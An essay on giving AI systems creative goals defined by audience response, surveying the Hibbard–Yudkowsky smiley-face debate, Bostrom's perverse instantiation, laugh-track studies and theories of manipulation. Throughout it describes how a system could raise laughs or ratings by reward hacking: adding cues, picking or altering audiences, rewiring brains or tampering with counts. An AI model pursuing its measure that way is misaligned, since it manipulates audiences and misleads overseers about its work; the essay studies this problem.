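# Specifying creative goals by their effect on an audience, and the incentive to manipulate

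## Why creative goals are specified by their effects

An effect-based target defines an AI system's goal by a measured response in people, such as laughter, a rating or time spent reading, instead of by properties of what the system makes. An example is "Write something that makes people laugh." The work is what the system makes, here a joke; the judge is the people whose response counts; and the measure is the resulting number, such as the count of laughs in a room. Developers use such targets for jokes, stories and videos because nobody has a better description of success to give a machine. But a system can raise the measure either by making better work or by acting on the people and instruments that produce the number.

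A request for a joke is hard to turn into a formula about the text. The formula might require a set-up, a punchline and a surprise, but many texts meet those requirements without being funny. Adding more requirements does not help much, because whether a joke is funny depends largely on things outside the text, such as what the listeners know, whether they have heard it before and who is telling it. Laughter, however, is easy to count with a microphone or a button that listeners press.

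The same difficulty also arises outside comedy. *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value. Many terms on the list seem to have no simple definition that separates the valuable forms from the worthless ones, so nobody could write the list as a page of code. The entry offers this as an intuition, because proving it would require a settled account of what makes anything valuable.

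### Limited tasks and the steering problem

One proposal for making powerful AI safer is to avoid giving it open-ended goals. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level abilities or better, that follows a series of human orders, each of which can be completed with a limited amount of effort. If told to paint one car pink, it paints one car and stops. It can ask its users questions during the task, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. A technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) similarly distinguishes systems that improve themselves without limit from tools that complete assigned tasks with assigned resources.

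The proposal still needs someone to say what counts as doing the task. According to Arbital, this should be easier for a single task than for the whole of human value, but still hard. For example, the definition of "cure cancer" has to exclude killing the patients. A user who wants a joke can ask for just one, under a hundred words, written with a minute of computing time. These limits may affect the incentive to influence an audience, but they don't define "funny", so the user asks for a joke that will make most of the people in the room laugh.

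In the comments under the page, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that a system could carry out instructions without good predictions about the user. He thought that even following an order to do no harm involves predicting what the user would describe as a harm. Someone replied that a cautious system might make a burrito without forecasting what people would think of burrito-making machines. That reply is persuasive for burritos, but Christiano's point holds for jokes, because writing a joke mostly involves predicting what the listener will find funny.

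Christiano had described the wider difficulty in a 2014 essay that survives on Arbital as *The steering problem*. He asks whether programmers who could use human-level cognitive abilities as a black box, without looking inside it, could write a program as useful as a well-motivated person with those abilities. "Be as useful as possible" lacks the clear meaning that predicting well and planning well have. Christiano adds that the way forward would be unclear even with a box that could run any algorithm in a single step.

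Christiano's example is a capable AI running an academic conference. The organisers could try to specify exactly what makes a conference good, which looks slow or impossible. They could have the AI imitate successful organisers, but then it could never do better than those organisers did, and it would probably do worse unless someone explained which of their habits mattered. Or they could tell it to maximise their satisfaction with the conference, in which case, he writes, "we'll get what we measure". A thorough evaluation would add greatly to the cost, and a superficial one would produce a conference that does well on superficial metrics.

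A developer who wants a machine to write jokes can have it imitate existing ones, which works much better than it did in 2014. A language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can write passable jokes because people have already written so many. But imitation reproduces ordinary jokes as readily as good ones, so a developer who wants better jokes needs a signal of which ones are good. The easiest signal to get is an audience's response.

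### How a response becomes a target

Developers can train a system to seek an audience response, such as laughter, through reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, receives a number called a reward for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Wolf-Brenner (2021), in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, pictures a mouse in a maze of food and traps. The mouse has a fixed list of actions, such as turning, waiting, gnawing and jumping, and over many mazes it learns which combinations bring the most food and the fewest traps. If the target is laughter, laughs replace the food. A live audience can't judge millions of drafts, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on people's recorded preferences and use its scores for new outputs as the reward.

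Laughs and scores are both proxies for something harder to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Applause may be a good enough guide to quality among the jokes comedians ordinarily write, but a bad one among whatever a system finds when it searches for applause alone. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system exploits such a gap. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes reward hacking as using loopholes to maximise reward without achieving the intended goal.

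### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiley faces

People were debating whether it is safe to maximise a human response before today's systems were trained on such responses. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving robots emotions instead of written laws. He thought laws were ambiguous and worried that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes in the ones governing its conduct, as a lawyer might. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned recognition into more complex machines as the source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are not.

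Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, and one that valued human company might impose itself on people who wanted to be alone. His column ends with a message to future machines, in which he wishes he could laugh at their jokes.

In May 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) objected on a mailing list that a machine could satisfy Hibbard's definition with a happiness drug or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. Hibbard replied in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that intelligence consists in modelling the world and predicting the long-term effects of behaviour, and that an intelligent mind would come to connect human happiness with family, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and addiction. He wrote that he valued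 the happiness he heard in his wife's voice, but had never been tempted to drug her or replace her with a doll and a recording.

By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces. In a draft chapter for a book on catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky asked whether a powerful machine with Hibbard's hard-wired recogniser would tile the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, a message to the same list, replied that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will recognise human expressions better than we do and will "certainly not be fooled". Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that the scenario requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny drawing from a human face.

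In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that a machine that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles is foolish only by comparison with what its programmers intended. Training produces some rule that sorts the examples correctly, which may not be the rule they intended. Nobody corrects the machine while it is too weak to make molecular smiley faces, and by the time it can make them, it is too late to correct it.

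Six days later Yudkowsky distinguished telling two images apart from classifying them as good or bad examples, two abilities that the word "fooled" conflates. Telling them apart is trivial because it only requires comparing pixels, but classifying them requires information that the images do not contain. For example, the training data might hold three human smiles, marked plus, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked minus. Later the machine meets new human smiles and some molecular smiley faces. A rule that marks only the human smiles as plus fits the training data, but so does a rule that marks both kinds of smile as plus. Making the machine more intelligent does not determine which rule it has learned, or which one its reward follows.

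Hibbard rejected this, arguing that people agree very widely about what a human being is, and that a sufficiently intelligent system rewarded for agreeing with them will learn the consensus. He had already revised his design along these lines in 2004. One process would keep learning to recognise happiness from human agreement, while another would learn how to behave from the happiness the first recognised. Yudkowsky thought this moved the problem to recognising agreement, because the system might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

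Later progress has supported Hibbard's view that machines can learn the concept of happiness. Current AI models readily distinguish a drawn smiley face from a happy person. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* reports a still-current objection that a machine that reduced happiness to a count of smileys would hardly deserve to be called intelligent. But Yudkowsky's distinction between what a system can recognise and what its reward counts still holds. A system may know that a sound is recorded laughter while its reward, measured by a microphone, counts the recording as laughter from the audience.

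### Real smiles by other means

The happiness drug of 2003 raised a different problem, which Robin Lee Powell returned to in the 2006 thread. He argued that a machine that understood people very well could find the pleasure centres in their brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that most of us would not recognise people in that condition as having long-term life satisfaction. He asked why a machine that recognised this too would do something Powell could see those people would not want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine would be guided only by their happiness.

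Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion when he retold the dispute in *Magical Categories* (Read the Sequences). He granted Hibbard a concept of "smile" that covers every expression Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so the design appears to work. Once it is strong enough, it can wire faces into a permanent smile.

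In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) conceded this part of the criticism, but not the part about smiley faces. He wrote that his 2001 proposal might cause machines to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness. The book illustrates this with an agent that earns reward by helping a person, then operates on the person's brain so that the reward arrives whether it helps or not. His remedy was to evaluate future outcomes by people's present values, so that the machine would gain nothing by changing those values.

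The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, gave the problem its best-known example. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for a system that satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. The philosopher John Danaher explains the example for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Programmers who set the goal "make us smile" may imagine a machine that tells funny jokes, but paralysing people's facial muscles into a fixed smile takes less work. If the programmers rule out interference with the muscles, the machine can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to "make us happy", it can implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

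It would not help if the machine understood what its programmers meant. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's notes on the chapter for an online reading group, explains that the machine's goal is to make people smile, not to do what the programmers had in mind. One member of the group contrasted this with the genies of fiction, which twist a wish to teach a lesson about rash wishing. Bostrom's machine has no such purpose, but does what the goal describes and sacrifices whatever the goal leaves out.

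The example shows that paralysis satisfies the target as well as a joke does, and more easily. Evidence from real systems is needed to show whether a system in training would find and use such a route. The example also doesn't help much with judging milder influence, because everyone agrees that paralysing a face is wrong, while far fewer people would object to a system that puts an audience in a good mood before the joke.

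Wolf-Brenner objects to Bostrom's definition itself. "Make us smile" leaves open what counts as a smile, whether the machine should aim at the number, duration or intensity of smiles, and who "us" is. If someone asks for a sandwich without mentioning that they are vegetarian, he argues, a cook who serves ham and cheese has not violated their intentions. It can be unclear what people intended even when the goal is exact. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of move 37 of the second game, which the program estimated a human would have played with a probability of one in 10,000. Its designers intended it to win but had not intended that move. People use AI largely to find solutions they have not thought of, and it seems contradictory to intend a solution while still searching for it.

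This is a good objection to treating every unforeseen route as a failure, especially in comedy, where a joke the developer had foreseen would not be very funny. But the rules of Go define winning, so any legal route to a win will do. A smile is only a proxy for what the person who asked for a joke wanted, so it matters how the smile came about.

A goal specified by laughter can fail in two ways. The measure can misread the effect, counting a picture as a smile or a recording as an audience, even if nobody laughed. Or people can really laugh, but because of something other than a good joke, such as a drug, an electrode or, far less dramatically, a change in their mood or standards. A better recogniser can correct the first failure but not the second, because the laughter it detects is real. The second is the larger problem for creative goals, and it can arise without a superintelligence, as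 long as the target counts laughs and the system has some way of getting them besides the joke.

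## What laughter, ratings and engagement measure, and what else raises them

For a joke to raise the number a system learns from, it has to amuse a listener, the listener has to show it, and a person or device has to record the reaction. Things other than the joke affect each step. A listener in a bad mood may not be amused, an amused listener may keep a straight face, and a microphone may pick up one loud laugh at the front and miss a row of quiet ones at the back.

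### What each measure records

Laughter tends to follow amusement. In *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*, Mitschke, Ziereis and colleagues (2025) attached electrodes to the faces of 40 people listening to jokes. The muscles used in smiling were more active for jokes the listeners then rated funnier. In one experiment from *Canned Emotions* (Baranowski, Teichmann and Hecht, 2017), an experimenter scored how amused people looked while they watched film clips. The scores correlated at 0.57 with the amusement the viewers reported. The experimenter knew which condition each viewer was in, so the true figure may be lower.

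People can be amused without laughing. When Mitschke and colleagues told listeners to keep a straight face, their smiling muscles became less active, but their average rating of the jokes barely changed, from 2.27 to 2.25 on a five-point scale. People also laugh out of politeness, embarrassment or nervousness, without being amused. The behavioural researcher Michael Norton described an example to the Boston broadcaster WGBH (2020). Members of a group each watched a funny video alone and then met, but one of them had watched a different video. That person felt excluded but laughed along with the others, and a count of laughs in the room would have included theirs.

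A laugh count also depends heavily on whether people are alone or with others. The Association for Psychological Science reports that people are 30 times more likely to laugh with others than alone, and quotes the psychologist Robert Provine, who wrote that "the necessary stimulus for laughter is not a joke, but another person". Most laughter occurs in conversation, where people use it to show affiliation and agreement, according to *Mapping the differential impact of spontaneous and conversational laughter* (Cai, Lavan and colleagues, 2024).

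Funniness ratings record people's judgements instead, so they can capture amusement that nobody showed. But raters disagree a lot. In *The Relative Importance of Joke and Audience Characteristics in Eliciting Amusement* (2022), Rosenbusch, Evans and Zeelenberg ran five studies with between 118 and 54,905 participants. Differences between jokes explained the least variation in ratings. Differences between raters, some of whom find most things funny, explained more, and the match between a particular rater and a particular joke explained the most. Averaging over many people makes a rating more reliable, but the average describes that group's taste, and another group may prefer different jokes.

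Researchers can also ask people what they felt. Baranowski and colleagues had viewers score 16 emotions from 0 to 8 after each clip, and separately asked whether they liked the clip and would want to see the rest of the film. Recorded laughter raised the viewers' reported amusement but did not significantly change how much they liked the clips. A system would therefore have had a reason to add the laughter if it were trained to raise amusement, but not if it were trained to raise liking.

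Some people give high marks more readily than others. Asking which of two works is funnier avoids this problem because everyone has to choose one. But the choice doesn't show whether either work was any good, and a person with no real preference still has to pick.

Engagement is behaviour that a company counts as interest, such as clicks, likes, viewing time and return visits. It is easy to record because nobody has to answer a question. But people click before they have read the story, so clicks mostly measure the appeal of the title and picture. Reading time goes up when a story is gripping, but also when it is long, confusing or left open on a screen. Neither clicks nor reading time record the reader's opinion of the work, and what people say they want can differ from what they click on, as platform data will show later.

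### Cartoon captions rated by a crowd

*The New Yorker*'s caption contest has produced some of the largest sets of humour ratings. Each week the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. Readers send in more than 6,000, according to *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), and the editors choose three finalists. Separately, visitors to a website rate captions as "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny", and each caption's score is the average of its ratings. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) assembled data from about 250 of these contests, with more than 114 million ratings.

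That enormous total works out to only about 73 ratings per caption, since an average contest has about 445,000 ratings for 6,100 captions. The website also spreads the ratings unevenly because it uses bandit sampling, which chooses the captions to show next based on the ratings so far. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for language models that includes the captions, reports that each caption received between a few dozen and a few thousand ratings.

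If the three marks count as 1, 2 and 3, their standard deviation is at most 1, so the standard error of an average (the typical size of its error from chance) is at most 1 divided by the square root of the number of raters. That limit is 0.17 points for 36 raters and 0.02 for 2,500. The crowd can therefore tell a very good caption from a poor one, but the order of two middling captions with a few dozen votes each may be mostly due to chance.

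Collecting more votes would not settle whose taste should count. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of captions to a professional with long experience of the contest and to 21 other people. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Pairs of captions | Expert | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Built from finalist captions | 100% | 66% |
| Crowd's top ten against ranks 1000–1009 | 60% | 55% |
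| Crowd's ranks 30–39 against 300–309 | 40% | 52% |

Vural and colleagues attribute the expert's results to a known difference between editors, who look for originality and craft, and the crowd, which prefers more accessible captions. That is plausible, but with only one expert, tested on part of the material, the 40% could be due to chance. More strikingly, when non-experts were shown one of the crowd's ten favourites next to a caption ranked about a thousand places lower, they picked the favourite only slightly more often than chance. An average over hundreds of strangers is a poor guide to which of two captions a given reader will prefer, as one would expect if ratings vary mostly with how well a joke suits the particular rater.

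*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses the editors' choice, rather than the crowd's ratings, as its main label for captions and keeps the ratings as a separate label. The median caption among the 18,750 with ratings had 123 votes. The paper also reports that a program trained to separate captions by their labels at first scored 0.996, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That success came entirely from differences in how the captions were formatted, so using this version as a judge would have rewarded formatting. The score later fell to 0.730.

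### Six ways to raise the number

A comedian, a broadcaster or an AI system can raise an audience measure in six ways.

- Make better work. In *Neural Correlates of Hostile Jokes*, people gave jokes an average of about 2.8 on a four-point scale and comparable texts that were not jokes about 1.9.
- Add cues, inside or around the work, that it is funny. The television laugh track is the best-known example. The sound engineer Charley Douglass began recording his own in 1950, because he hated dealing with the inappropriate laughter of live audiences.
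- Choose who is in the audience. A comedian can perform for fans, or for people who laugh at almost anything. In *Why do people laugh?*, Rosenbusch draws the practical lesson that a person who wants laughs should know the audience instead of looking for the best joke in the world.
- Change the judge's mood or expectations. When a joke failed, the talk-show host Johnny Carson would say something like "Tough crowd", and this often brought the audience back to his side. Early radio listeners did not always realise that a programme was meant to be funny, according to Scientific American's *Real Laughs Motivate More Guffaws*, so producers began recording comedies in front of an audience.
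- Change the judge's lasting tastes. A long-running series teaches its viewers its characters and catchphrases, until a line that would mean nothing to a newcomer gets a laugh from a regular. A good mood wears off by the next day, but a taste for a certain kind of joke affects how a person judges later work too.
- Interfere with the recording or the count. The producers of *Friends* recorded it in front of an audience and then amplified the laughter for some of the jokes that had gone down well, as Neuroscience News' *Canned laughter works and makes 'dad jokes' funny* reports. Anyone who measured the show's success from the broadcast would have heard more laughter than there was in the studio.

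The evidence for these routes is uneven. *A Complexity Science Account of Humor* found that people who reported a more positive mood before seeing humorous material rated it funnier, but this is only a correlation, and cheerful people may simply give higher ratings. The evidence that the audience matters is much stronger. Rosenbusch and Visser (2023), in *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques*, found that a person's age and personality hardly help to predict what they will find funny, whereas their earlier ratings help a great deal. Choosing an audience isn't always manipulative, though. A service that keeps those ratings could raise its average rating by finding each user a joke they will enjoy, which is what the user wants, or by sending a mediocre joke only to people who laugh at everything.

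The line between improving the work and adding a cue is also blurry. *Comedy is funnier when it is easier to process* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that ease of processing makes comedy funnier largely because it helps people make sense of the incongruity. A writer who shortens a clumsy sentence has improved the joke. A theatre that repairs its loudspeakers may get the same extra laughs without changing the script, and nobody would object.

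### Experiments with added laughter

Psychologists have tested added laughter more directly than other ways of raising ratings, because they can keep the joke fixed and change only the sound. In 2019 Qing Cai, Sophie Scott and colleagues at University College London chose 40 mediocre jokes, so that the ratings had room to rise. The New York Times' *With Dad Jokes, a Little Laugh Track Goes a Long Way* (2019) reports that a professional comedian recorded the jokes and 20 students rated them without laughter. More than 70 other adults, about two dozen of them autistic, then heard the same jokes followed by either forced or genuine laughter. One joke, about a dinosaur that pays its bills with Tyrannosaurus checks, scored about 2 out of 7 without laughter, more than 2.5 with forced laughter and more than 3 with genuine laughter.

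Smithsonian Magazine reports that forced laughter raised the jokes' ratings by 10% on average and genuine laughter by 15 to 20%, while The Loh Down on Science's *Chuckle Tracks* gives 5% and 13%. It is also unclear how much of the rise came from the laughter, because a different, smaller group rated the jokes without it. If the students in that group were harder to amuse than the other adults, that would explain some of the difference. The comparison between forced and genuine laughter doesn't have this weakness. In a 2024 follow-up with a similar result, Cai and colleagues played single funny words to 48 people, who rated them funnier with genuine laughter than with the controlled laughter of conversation.

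Mitschke and colleagues avoided the problem by having the same people rate jokes under both conditions. Their 41 participants each heard 60 jokes. After each punchline, they saw a three-second video of someone who either laughed or kept a neutral face. When participants could react freely, their average rating was 2.41 out of 5 after a laughing face and 2.07 after a neutral one.

That is a gain of about 8% of the scale's range. In *Neural Correlates of Hostile Jokes*, the ratings of jokes and of texts that were not jokes differed by about 29% of the range. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people and material. But turning a plain sentence into a joke is a far bigger improvement than a writer usually gets from revising a joke, so a cue that raises ratings by more than a quarter as much could easily rival the gain from revision.

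How much recorded laughter raises amusement depends on how good the material is. Baranowski and colleagues showed 30 students 27 clips from comedies, frightening films and neutral scenes, adding recorded laughter to some, recorded screams to others and nothing to the rest. Across all the clips, laughter raised amusement by 0.46 standard deviations compared with no added sound. For the comedies alone, the effect was practically zero. Earlier studies that they review found a similar pattern. Nosanchuk and Lightstone found in 1974 that laughter improved the ratings of weaker anecdotes but not of those that were already funny. In 2009 Lieberman and colleagues tested four episodes of *The Andy Griffith Show* and found that the laugh track made no difference to three of them and harmed the fourth, which stood out as the funniest. A system that can add laughter would thus gain most from it when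 its jokes are poor and it most needs to write better ones.

Laughter from people in the room raises amusement more than recorded laughter does. In a second experiment, Baranowski and colleagues seated each participant between two trained actors who posed as fellow participants and laughed at set moments. Amusement rose by 0.79 standard deviations over all the clips and by 0.63 for the comedies, which recorded laughter had not made more amusing.

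In a third experiment, three actors said their ratings aloud before the participant did. When the actors rated funny clips low and weak clips high, the 20 participants' ratings of comedies differed by about two points, on a scale from 0 to 8, from those of people who had earlier judged the clips without hearing anyone else's ratings. When the actors' ratings matched those earlier ones, the difference was less than a third of a point. Part of the larger shift may be politeness, because the participants also had to speak in front of the others, and we can't tell from a rating whether someone found a clip funnier or only said so.

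The effect of hearing laughter also depends on who listeners think is laughing. In *It's not funny if they're laughing*, Platow, Haslam and colleagues (2005) played a recording with or without laughter and varied whether listeners believed the laughing audience belonged to their own group. Listeners laughed more, and rated the material higher, only when they thought the laughter came from their own group. They probably couldn't have told this from the sound itself, since other experiments described in *Humor and Laughter, Playfulness and Cheerfulness* found that people cannot identify a group from its laughter. Lawson and colleagues (1998) found that laughter influenced people's evaluations less when they believed it was recorded rather than live.

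These results suggest that listeners treat laughter partly as evidence that other people found the joke good. Laughter is also contagious. Provine found that recorded laughter makes people laugh even without a joke. Contagion could therefore increase laughter without changing how good people think a joke is. In a 1973 experiment by Chapman, a laugh track made people laugh more and for longer but did not significantly raise their ratings of the jokes. Someone who only counted laughs would have concluded that the material had improved.

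A label saying who wrote a story could work in the same way as a label on the laughter. If readers rate a story lower when they believe a machine wrote it, a system can raise the story's rating by presenting it as a person's work, without changing the text. A fair comparison of two stories therefore needs the same author label on both, or no author label on either. Cues might also influence judges that are not people, and the later discussion of audience models includes laughter cues that raise a model's score.

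### Hired applause and padded books

Theatres used paid laughter long before psychologists tested its effect. Baranowski and colleagues recount that in ancient Greece and Rome, some members of the audience were paid to laugh at particular points in a comedy so that the others would join in. From the 16th century, French playhouses hired *claqueurs* to clap and cheer at set scenes and *rieurs* to laugh loudly at the jokes, and the practice later spread through Europe. Hired laughers add laughs that the play didn't cause, and they also prompt real laughs from the rest of the audience. Leaving them out of the count would remove their own laughs but not the ones they prompted.

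Since 2015 Amazon's Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service for e-books, has paid authors by the number of pages that subscribers read. Some publishers padded their books with repeated or unrelated material. Some also put a link near the front that took the reader straight to the end. For a time Amazon credited every page up to the furthest one the reader had reached, so a single tap could count as reading the whole book. Padding can work even when the count is accurate, because people do turn the extra pages.

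### How much of a rise comes from the jokes

Suppose an AI system writes a comedy set that gets 40 laughs, then revises the jokes for the next show. This time the theatre sells the tickets to fans, a warm-up act puts them in a good mood, and loudspeakers play recorded laughter after the punchlines. The audience laughs 52 times, not counting the recording. If the system is scored by the number of laughs, it gets credit for all 12 extra laughs, but the total doesn't show how many of them came from the revised jokes.

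The way to find out is to perform the revised jokes for a new audience chosen in the same way as the first one, with no warm-up and no added laughter. If they get 43 laughs, the revision was worth about 3. Trying the old jokes with all the extras completes the picture:

| | Ordinary audience, no cues | Fans, warm-up and added laughter |
|---|---|---|
| Old jokes | 40 | 50 |
| Revised jokes | 43 | 52 |

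In this example, the revision adds 3 laughs without the extras and 2 with them, while the extras add 10 laughs to the old jokes and 9 to the revised ones. Because weak jokes gain more from the extras, the 12 laughs can't be divided into a fixed share for the jokes and another for the extras. The first column shows whether the system has learned to write better jokes.

One performance of each version would not be enough. If laughs occurred independently of one another, a count of about 40 would typically vary by about 6, the square root of 40, from night to night. The difference between two shows would vary by nearly 10, so even the rise from 40 to 52 could be luck. To distinguish an average of 43 from an average of 40 with reasonable confidence, the theatre would need about 37 performances of each set. Real laughter spreads from person to person, so the counts would vary more and the theatre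 would need even more performances. A developer who can run only a few tests will find it much easier to detect the effect of the extras than that of the writing.

The new audience must also have had no earlier exposure to the system's material. If people in a city have been hearing its catchphrases for a year, another audience from that city will laugh at them too, and the testers will mistake a change in taste for an improvement in the jokes. Someone must also decide what counts as a cue to remove. Recorded laughter is easy to switch off, but a comedian's grin before the punchline can prompt a laugh in much the same way, and most people would consider the grin part of the act.

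## When moving an audience becomes manipulating it

A comedian's grin before a punchline and the punchline itself are both meant to make people laugh. Tragedies are meant to move people and speeches to persuade them, so changing an audience's state of mind can't in itself be a fault. If some ways of getting a laugh are objectionable, the reason must be how they work.

Whether a laugh shows that a joke was good is a separate question from whether someone wronged the audience to get it. People who inhale laughing gas at a party have agreed to it, so nobody has wronged them, but their laughter isn't evidence of how good the jokes are.

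### The case that the effect is the quality

On the simplest view, being funny just means making people laugh. Comedians work in much this way, trying lines in front of an audience and dropping any that get no laughs, however good they seemed at home. A critic who says a joke wasn't funny even though everyone else laughed may only mean "I didn't laugh." Theorists of comedy can't easily overrule the audience either, because they find their rules by studying what people laugh at. If this view is right, a laugh count directly measures funniness, and a system that raises the count has made funnier jokes.

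The philosopher David Hume describes a general version of this view in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, before qualifying it. According to this view, an opinion can be wrong because it refers to a matter of fact, but a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so "all sentiment is right". Hume accepts part of the argument, writing that the rules of art are only general observations about what has pleased people, and that a supposed fault isn't a fault if it pleases them.

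The simplest version of the argument, that a joke is funny if people laugh, fails when the laughter comes from laughing gas. The philosopher Berys Gaut (1998) points out in *Just Joking* that laughter caused by nitrous oxide expresses "nothing at all". A defender could reply that only laughter caused by the joke counts. But when a theatre plants laughers in the audience, the joke and the planted laughers together make the rest of the audience laugh. The defender then has to say which causes count, or what state the audience should be in, and counting laughs is no longer enough. The argument still shows that nobody can establish what is funny without consulting someone's response.

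### Hume's qualified judges

Hume thought some responses to a work are better evidence of its quality than others. To him, ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton was as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as a mountain. He thought a reader who is distracted, inexperienced or a friend of the author can't judge a poem, just as a man with a fever can't judge flavours. His standard is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicate feelings and practice, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice.

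Hume explains delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen tasted wine from a cask. One noticed a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and people ridiculed them both until someone emptied the cask and found a key on a leather thong. The story suggests that we can test how sensitive judges are without first agreeing on whether the wine is good.

A designer who followed Hume would collect responses from experienced raters in calm conditions, more than once. Hume recommends a second reading partly because florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon grows dull. A second reading on another day would also reduce the influence of a warm-up act. Rereading suits poems better than jokes, though, because a joke often depends on surprise. For jokes, a designer could instead check whether people still tell them years later, but few developers can wait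 that long for a training signal.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to find these judges. Hume raises it himself, and answers that whether someone has good sense and no prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. In practice, people often recognise a good judge by the works the judge prefers, which is circular. Testing raters on differences the designer has planted, like the key in the cask, avoids some of this circularity.

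Qualified judges also disagree without any of them being at fault. Hume thinks a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that comedy does not transfer easily from one era or nation to another. Distinguished critics would therefore be a poor source of feedback for a system that writes jokes for teenagers.

### Judging the work or the way it was made

In *The Affective Fallacy* (1949), the critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that judging a poem by what it does to readers confuses the poem with its results. In their view, a reader's report of tears or shivers gives a critic nothing to examine, whereas an account of the poem's language can explain why someone might feel that way. A designer who agreed would ask trained readers to assess the text, for example by checking whether a punchline follows from its set-up. But this brings back the search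 for a formula, which effect-based targets were meant to avoid. A joke is also harder to separate from its results than a poem is.

R. G. Collingwood's *The Principles of Art* (1938) distinguishes arousing an emotion from expressing one. Someone who sets out to arouse an emotion decides in advance which one to produce and chooses the means, without needing to feel it. An artist, for Collingwood, starts with an unclear emotion and comes to understand it by expressing it, and the audience can then understand it too. An effect-based target fits the first description because it fixes the response and leaves the system to search for the means. Counting laughs or tears could not reveal which process produced a work, so a designer would have to study the drafting or ask readers whether the work had made a feeling clearer to them. The objection is that this distinction excludes too much, since a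 gag writer who plans every laugh may write excellent jokes.

### Amusement that a joke merits

Gaut's definition still refers to the audience's response, but a joke is funny if it merits amusement, whether or not it causes any. He writes that the ancient Romans may have found it hilarious to watch animals tear slaves apart, but that doesn't make it funny. Words like "boring" and "moving" work the same way. People who disagree about whether a book is boring point to what is or isn't interesting in it rather than conducting a survey.

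The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson hold a similar view. According to a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, something is funny when amusement is a fitting response to it, and causing amusement is not enough. Patridge and Jordan (2018) favour a version in which something is funny if it provides sufficient reason, of the right kind, for amusement. Being paid to laugh would be a reason of the wrong kind, because the payment has nothing to do with the joke.

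Philosophers disagree about whether moral flaws make a joke less funny. Gaut argues that a vicious attitude in the teller counts against a joke's humour, although a clever joke may still be funny. On his view, a joke about the Irish is flawed when a bigot tells it but may not be when someone sympathetic does. D'Arms and Jacobson think it is a fallacy to infer that a joke isn't funny from the fact that it would be wrong to be amused by it. *Against the Moralistic Fallacy* (2012) agrees that jokes can be funny despite strong moral objections, but disputes the claim that morality never affects how funny they are.

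A designer could respond to this dispute by asking raters separately whether a joke is funny and whether it is wrong to laugh at it. Raters could also say what in the joke deserves the laugh, which would help to expose laughs that had another cause. But people don't always know why they laughed, and no instrument can measure whether a joke deserves a laugh. Gaut says that the reactions that matter are those of suitably qualified observers, which brings back Hume's problem of finding them. His view also complicates the advice to hide the author's identity in a test. If the teller's attitude is part of what makes a joke funny, hiding the teller removes some of the humour along with the bias.

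### What makes influence manipulative

An undeserved laugh is poor evidence that a joke is good, but getting one isn't necessarily manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) reviews several attempts to define manipulation.

On some definitions, manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as people imagine, but few real tactics bypass deliberation completely. If any non-rational influence counts, then manipulation includes graphic warnings about smoking, dressing up for a date, most comedy and nearly all music. Another definition limits manipulation to hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation is often open. For example, a father repeatedly tells his grown daughter that her parents will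 be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip even though she can see what he is doing. Klenk also finds it odd that a salesman's trick should stop being manipulation just because the customer sees through it.

Another account treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to give someone a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, attention to the wrong thing or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this as the most influential account but rejects it. The account suits comedy because it uses the same idea of a fitting response as Gaut, but that also means someone must judge how much amusement a joke merits. It has trouble with nagging and peer pressure, which can work without deceiving anyone, so some philosophers count pressure as manipulation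 too.

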